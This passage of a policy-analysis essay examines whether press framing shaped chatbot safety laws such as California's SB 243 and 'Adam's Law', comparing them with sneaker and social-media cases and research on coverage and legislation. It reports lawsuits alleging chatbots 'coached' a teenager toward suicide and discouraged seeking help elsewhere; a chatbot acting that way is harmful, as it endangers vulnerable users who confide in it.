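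The industry publicly argues that general-purpose systems should be exempt because people are less likely to mistake them for a person, so reminders and audits add cost without much benefit. That argument makes some sense for a rule against deception but little for a rule about suicide, because Adam Raine did not need to think ChatGPT was human to confide in it. A legislator could copy every duty in SB 243 and still exclude the product he used by changing one definition.

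### Changes before the laws required them

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and released them at the end of September 2025. A parent who linked accounts with a teenager could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. Adam's Law later included many similar measures. It differs mainly in making the restrictions the default, whereas OpenAI's first controls depended on a parent finding them and a teenager agreeing to link accounts.

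In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18. California's SB 243, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, did not require this, and Adam's Law does not require it now. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, with additional safeguards, on 18 August 2026, about two weeks before legislators passed Adam's Law.

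Both companies made these changes under pressure, though nobody had ordered them to. Bereaved parents were suing them, and legislators were debating stricter rules. The changes may also have made later regulation easier, since a company has less reason to fight a requirement it already meets.

### Free speech, privacy and support

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the April 2025 version of SB 243 on First Amendment grounds. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content, requiring the state to have a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. The group accepted that preventing suicide was probably such a purpose, but it considered the required "protocol" too vague. It also doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience.

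Legislators answered the second objection by removing the ban on unpredictable rewards. If other judges share Conway's doubts about whether a chatbot's output is speech, the first objection will also be weaker, though a required warning still compels the company itself to speak. Adam's Law is more vulnerable to a challenge than SB 243 because it lists the subjects and tones a company must try to keep out of conversations with children. Courts give states more leeway to protect minors, and the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025. But a rule against "excessive praise" is very different from a rule about pornography, and a judge may well ask how a company should measure such praise.

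Rules for children raise a privacy problem because a company must know which users are children. TechNet called age verification intrusive and costly. SB 243 largely avoided the issue by applying its strictest duties only to users the company knew were minors, which gave companies a reason not to check users' ages. Adam's Law relies on an age range supplied by a phone's operating system or app store, so a chatbot company need not collect identity documents. A company can also give every user the children's protections.

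A teenager's privacy concern may instead be that a parent will find out. One who confides in a chatbot about an abusive father has good reason to worry about an alert to the family. Under the law, companies must not notify a parent about a threat of self-harm if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. The exception is sensible, but a company may have to judge that risk from the child's account alone.

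The hardest objection to these laws is that some people find chatbots helpful. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) accepted that chatbots can offer "support and comfort", and some Replika users credited theirs with ending their suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law lets teenagers keep using chatbots and expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But companies must try to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, and the easiest way to comply may be to make it change the subject whenever a child is upset.

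Supporters can reply that the law also requires companies to stop chatbots from discouraging children from seeking help elsewhere, and that crisis services have trained people who can act. Whether a referral helps depends on how the chatbot makes it. In 2025 the Assembly committee's staff read SB 243 as requiring "immediate interruption" of a conversation about suicide, but the final text calls for a notification and does not say that the conversation must stop. If OpenAI's advisers were right to favour continuing the conversation, a cautious company that ends it after showing a hotline number could comply with the law and still leave a child worse off.

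## Did coverage come first, and did the law follow its frame?

If press frames decide where regulation lands, reporters should settle on a culprit before legislators act, and the law should then bind that culprit.

| | Sneakers | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the press put most of the blame | Mixed: attackers, society and shoe companies | Bullies at first, platforms later | The chatbot or its maker |
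| Whom families or states sued | No known case against a shoe company | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | Character.AI, Google and OpenAI |
| Documents | A shopkeeper's memory of sales talk | Meta's internal research, leaked in 2021 | Chat logs |
| Whom the law bound | Students | Harassers, then platforms, with age limits in some places | Chatbot companies |
| First national coverage | May 1990 | November 2007 | October 2024 in the United States |
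| First major law | California's law on school uniforms, 1994 | Missouri's harassment law, May 2008 | California's SB 243, October 2025 |
| Time between them | About four years | Six months | Just under a year |

Framing seems to explain the law well for social media and chatbots but poorly for sneakers. However, the times in the last row depend on which report counts as the start of coverage and which law counts as major.

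### How the starting date changes the interval

Each interval runs from the first national report to the day legislators passed the law or a governor signed it. For example, The New York Times published its story about Sewell Setzer on 23 October 2024, and Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, 355 days later. Other starting dates are just as defensible.

| Start | Law | Interval |
|---|---|---|
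| Telander's article, May 1990 | Uniforms in California, 1994 | About 4 years |
| Telander's article, May 1990 | Any law on the price, supply or advertising of sneakers | None after 36 years |
| Megan Meier's death becomes national news, November 2007 | Missouri's harassment law, May 2008 | 6 months |
| The same coverage | California's law on platform design, 2022 | About 15 years |
| Ian Russell's BBC interview, January 2019 | Britain's Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
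| The Facebook Files, September 2021 | California's law on platform design, 2022 | About a year |
| La Libre on the Belgian man, March 2023 | SB 243, October 2025 | 2 years 6 months |
| The New York Times on Sewell Setzer, October 2024 | SB 243, October 2025 | 355 days |
| The New York Times on Adam Raine, August 2025 | SB 243, October 2025 | 48 days |

The shortest interval between coverage and law, for California's SB 243, is the most misleading. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 on 3 June 2025, according to a later California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The first report of Adam's death came twelve weeks after that vote, so it may have affected the final text, but it can't have prompted the bill.

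The interval also depends on which law is counted as the first major one. SB 243 built on earlier moves in other states, including New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, and counting New York's companion law as the first would shorten the interval.

Laws that bind companies came about 15 years after coverage began for social media and less than a year after for chatbots, while sneaker companies still face no such law. The chatbot law came quickly partly because legislators who took up chatbots in 2025 had already spent years on social media bills, and the law firm that represented Garcia had already sued Meta. The shorter wait therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the press has become more powerful.

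### Which predictions fail

The three views make different predictions about whom the law should bind. Social media takes up two rows because the culprit changed.

| | Press frames decide | Courts and campaigns decide | Victims' standing decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneakers | Fails: some duty on shoe companies | Holds: no duty on companies that nobody sued | Holds: officials restrict children who were disproportionately poor and Black |
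| Social media, 2007–08 | Holds: a law against harassers | Fails: little action, since nobody had sued | Unclear: a culprit, but the view doesn't predict which |
| Social media since 2019 | Partly fails: duties on platforms, which Congress never passed and some states combined with age limits | Partly fails: duties on platforms, which Congress never passed despite leaks, lawsuits and bereaved parents | Fails: no change of culprit, since the best-known victims were much alike |
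| Chatbots | Holds: duties on companies | Holds: duties on companies, which lobbyists weakened | Holds, but few studies record the victims' race or class |

Sneakers are the hardest case for the theory that law follows press framing. Sports Illustrated put Air Jordans on its cover, and columnists demanded cheaper shoes and different commercials, but no legislature imposed either. The coverage was mixed and therefore favoured no particular target. Explaining the lack of legislation this way makes the theory much less useful, though, because a great deal of coverage is mixed, including the coverage before the 1994 crime law.

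A more modest claim still holds, that legislators rarely adopt a remedy nobody has discussed. The sneaker coverage shows only that discussing a remedy is not enough to get it adopted. A company may get through years of bad publicity without a new law if it is hard to sue and its product injures nobody.

Age limits also make it hard to say whether the law followed the press's frame. In September 2026 California passed a set of laws that Lecher's headline described as "banning teens from 'addictive' social media". As in Florida and Australia, the laws restrict young users' access to a product that is itself blamed for the harm.

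An age limit can also work differently. In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring companies to block "harmful features" for users under 18 (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). One of these features is pretending to be a friend. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) called the restrictions "farther-reaching". A 15-year-old can still use a chatbot under this law, but the company must supply one without the harmful features.

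Press framing may explain why both kinds of law threaten companies, not children, with penalties. It does not explain why legislators in one state banned the feature while those in another barred children from using the product. Both kinds of law therefore only partly support the idea that the law followed the coverage's frame.

### Looking for traces

Comparing coverage with laws shows whether they match, but not whether one caused the other. To test for causation, political scientists use process tracing, in which they work out what evidence each explanation should have left and then look for it.

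Suppose that, in the invented scooter case, legislators make proof of age compulsory six months after the third reporter's story. If a draft of the bill is older than the story, the story did not inspire it. This is a hoop test, which can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm one. If the bill's sponsor mentions the boy in a speech, that is weak evidence, known as a straw in the wind, because politicians often attach a sad story to a bill they already wanted. An email showing that the sponsor read the story, dropped a plan for compulsory helmets and asked for age checks instead would be a smoking gun. Such emails are rare, so the absence of one proves little.

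To prove that a story changed a law, a researcher would therefore need a record of what legislators intended beforehand, a record of the change, and a match between the change and something in the story. The researcher would also have to rule out other sources. If the family's lawyer had given the staff's warning to both the reporter and the bill's sponsor, the sponsor might have changed the bill even without the newspaper's story.

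SB 243 meets the conditions necessary for the Setzer coverage to have influenced it, but they don't prove that it did. The New York Times story came out before Padilla introduced the bill, and the analysis for the April 2025 hearing quoted the story. StateScoop's description of the bill as "partly inspired" by Sewell's death is weak evidence of that influence.

In the analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff gave different reasons for different duties. They tied the suicide protocol to "the tragic incidents of self-harm and suicide", and the ban on unpredictable rewards to the addictive nature of chatbots, about which they had quoted an MIT Technology Review article. The final law kept a version of the protocol and dropped the ban. We would expect this outcome if stories about deaths made some duties politically harder to remove, but also if companies fought hardest over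 the duties that would cost them most.

Nearly all the press coverage cited in the analysis is about lawsuits. The Associated Press headline ends with "a lawsuit against its creator alleges", The Washington Post's ends with "Now his mom is suing", and NPR's begins with "Lawsuit". The Belgian man's death is a rough comparison. It made international news in 2023 without a lawsuit, but Padilla introduced his bill only after American families had sued. However, the man was an adult in another country, which may have mattered more to Californian legislators than the lack of a lawsuit.

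The lawyers' language also persisted after the first reports. When the Raines sued, an Associated Press headline used "coached" and attributed the claim to them. A year later Adam's mother, Maria Raine, held his photograph at an event for California's new laws. The caption in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that Adam died "after being “coached” by a chatbot". The caption kept the quotation marks but no longer attributed the word, and no court had decided whether the claim was true.

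Missouri's harassment law is better evidence that press coverage influenced legislation. Legislators left the law alone for 13 months after Megan Meier's death, then changed it within six months of the first national reports. Nobody had sued, so the coverage seems to be the only new factor. This shows that the coverage mattered, but not that its frame did. Drew, an adult neighbour, really had been involved, and legislators might still have seen her as the obvious target if reporters had written more about MySpace.

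Later laws are harder to count as separate evidence. By June 2026 eleven states had passed chatbot laws, and *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found them "more alike than they are different". One legislature may have reacted to the news and the other ten borrowed from it or from one another. Committee staff also reuse material. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2026 analysis of Adam's Law reprinted NPR paragraphs about Character.AI that were 16 months old and had already appeared in the 2025 analysis.

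### When nobody knows who made the product

In all three cases everyone knew which company sold the product. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied a much wider range of harms. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when they downloaded it in March 2025. They recorded who was harmed, who developed the system and who put it into use. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a public response.

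Incidents were more likely to draw a response when both the developer and the deployer were unknown than when one organisation had filled both roles. Those with both unknown made up 9.4 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with a response. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response. This means about 14 of 90 incidents in the first group drew a response, compared with about 16 of 433 in the second.

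Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, accounted for 80 percent of the incidents with no known developer or deployer. In the best-documented case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned in 2023 that someone had circulated fake nude images of more than 30 girls. Police never recovered an image. Parents organised, a 14-year-old student started a charity and lobbied in Washington, and the state promised a new law. Two members of Congress reintroduced a bill to criminalise sharing such images without consent.

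Richards and colleagues think the lack of any legal recourse drove these demands. Unlike a family that can sue a company, the girls in Westfield had to ask for a new law. If so, lawsuits sometimes replace legislation, as Haltom and McCann suspected with guns. In the chatbot cases, though, families sued and lobbied at the same time. The deepfake debate also had a narrow frame. Legislators focused on the people who made or shared the images, and public discussion largely ignored the social media companies whose services let them stay anonymous.

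The comparison is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because "response" meant different things for different incidents. The editors meant to tag official statements from developers and deployers, but they also tagged reactions from parents, police and politicians. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official statements from a developer or deployer. When the developer is unknown, a tagged response can only be someone else's reaction. The figures are therefore better evidence that anonymous deepfakes provoke demands for law than that known companies escape accountability.

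The database is also a biased sample of AI harms. It depends on what English-language media find surprising or controversial, and on volunteers, a few of whom have submitted hundreds of reports. The number of reports on an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, doesn't measure how much attention it got. One prolific contributor said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. The database therefore can't be used to check whether more coverage led to more law.

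Some of the findings suggest that the response to an incident may depend on the victims' standing. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public in 2016, but began an official inquiry within a month of a later incident that harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and the two incidents differed in other ways. They also found hardly any responses when government agencies had harmed members of the public with AI, even in cases of wrongful arrest.

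### One crash, several culprits

The database includes 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. Critics have complained that people usually blame the driver after such a crash, but some journalists blamed the company when Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* examines the unusually full investigation of the first death of this kind.

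In May 2016 Joshua Brown was travelling through Florida in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. A white truck crossed the road, neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour. Tesla made the death public six weeks later in a blog post, so the company framed it before any reporter did. Tesla called the circumstances exceptional and said that the driver remained responsible for safe driving.

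Officials then reached different conclusions about the same crash:

- Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, examined Autopilot as a set of separate driving aids. It noted that the emergency braking was not designed for vehicles crossing the car's path, and it addressed its main recommendation to drivers, who were to read the manual.
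- The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, included Autopilot's design among the probable causes, because the system had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods. His hands had been off the wheel for 37 of the 37.5 minutes he spent on Autopilot.

These accounts are compatible. The truck driver should have given way, Brown would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck, and Tesla could have built a system that required his attention. Each body chose which of these facts to treat as the explanation. The choice mattered because the agency that can order a recall gave advice to drivers, while the board that faulted the design can only make recommendations.

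Reporters did not create any of these frames, though some pressed Tesla hard. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told them that if they put people off autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people". Brown's family did not blame the company and hoped his death would make the technology safer. Tesla changed its software so that drivers who ignored warnings could not use Autopilot for the rest of the trip. It did so before any law required it, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chats for minors.

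Stilgoe suggests that the regulator might have seen the crash differently if it had killed a pedestrian or another driver. The later coverage of emergency vehicles partly supports this. People may find it easier to blame the product when the victim never chose to use it, whatever the victim's race or class. Sneaker killings are an exception, because many victims had bought the shoes, though none had accepted a risk of murder.

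### The deaths that nobody wrote about

This comparison includes Telander's article, Megan Meier and Sewell Setzer because reporters made them famous. That is a serious flaw in a test of what coverage does, because every case had heavy coverage and we can't tell what legislators would have done without it. Famous cases also tend to have the clearest villains, the best documents and the most determined parents, any of which might have led to a law even without the coverage.

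The missing comparison is with deaths that drew little coverage. A researcher would need a list of deaths from a source other than the news, perhaps coroners' or court records, and could then compare those that became national stories with similar ones that didn't. Even this would not be enough if reporters pick the cases with the strongest evidence. Ideally, something unrelated to the deaths would determine which of them made the news.

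Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found that news coverage influenced whether the American government sent relief after natural disasters. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a boy shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, a similar Indian storm had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

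Eisensee and Strömberg then looked for the same pattern in about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. They measured how busy the news was by whether the Olympics were on and how many minutes the networks gave to their top three stories. Neither depends on how badly people abroad need help. Disasters were less likely to receive relief when other news was plentiful, even after allowing for the numbers killed and affected. The best explanation is that other news crowded out coverage of the disasters, and that officials respond to coverage.

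The study provides much stronger evidence than three famous cases can, but about a much easier decision. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone and release a small sum within days, while a law on chatbots needs votes in two chambers and must survive months of lobbying. The study also tests the effect of the amount of coverage rather than its framing.

In *Scandals, Lawsuits, and Politics*, Gainsborough (2021) compared American states that had experienced a child welfare scandal with states that had not. In an earlier version of the study, Gainsborough counted a child's death or injury as a scandal if the state's largest newspaper ran at least three stories about how the child welfare agency had contributed to it. From 2002 to 2004, states with a recent scandal passed more child welfare laws, but they did not increase their spending.

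In the same study, states that had recently settled a lawsuit by agreeing to reforms also passed more laws, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Gainsborough allowed for other differences between states. This is slight evidence that the press influenced legislation more than the courts did, although the gap between the two results could be due to chance. An agency's worst failures may also have led to both the newspaper stories and the laws.

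Gainsborough's definition of a scandal includes only stories that framed the agency as at fault, so we don't know whether stories that blamed only the parents would have been followed by as many laws, or by harsher sentences instead.

*Media coverage of agency-related child maltreatment fatalities* (Douglas, 2009) likewise found that heavy coverage of children's deaths was associated with new state laws meant to prevent further deaths. A follow-up, *Child maltreatment fatalities* (2011), found no fall in the death rate in states that had passed such laws.

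Researchers could apply the disaster method to chatbots by comparing lawsuits that families filed in quiet weeks with those filed during an election or a war. But NPR had counted only about 75 such lawsuits by September 2026, and states copy one another's laws, so there may be too few independent cases for a clear answer. Testing the frame's effect would be harder still, because it would require something that changed how reporters explained a death without also changing the evidence, the lawyers or the victim.
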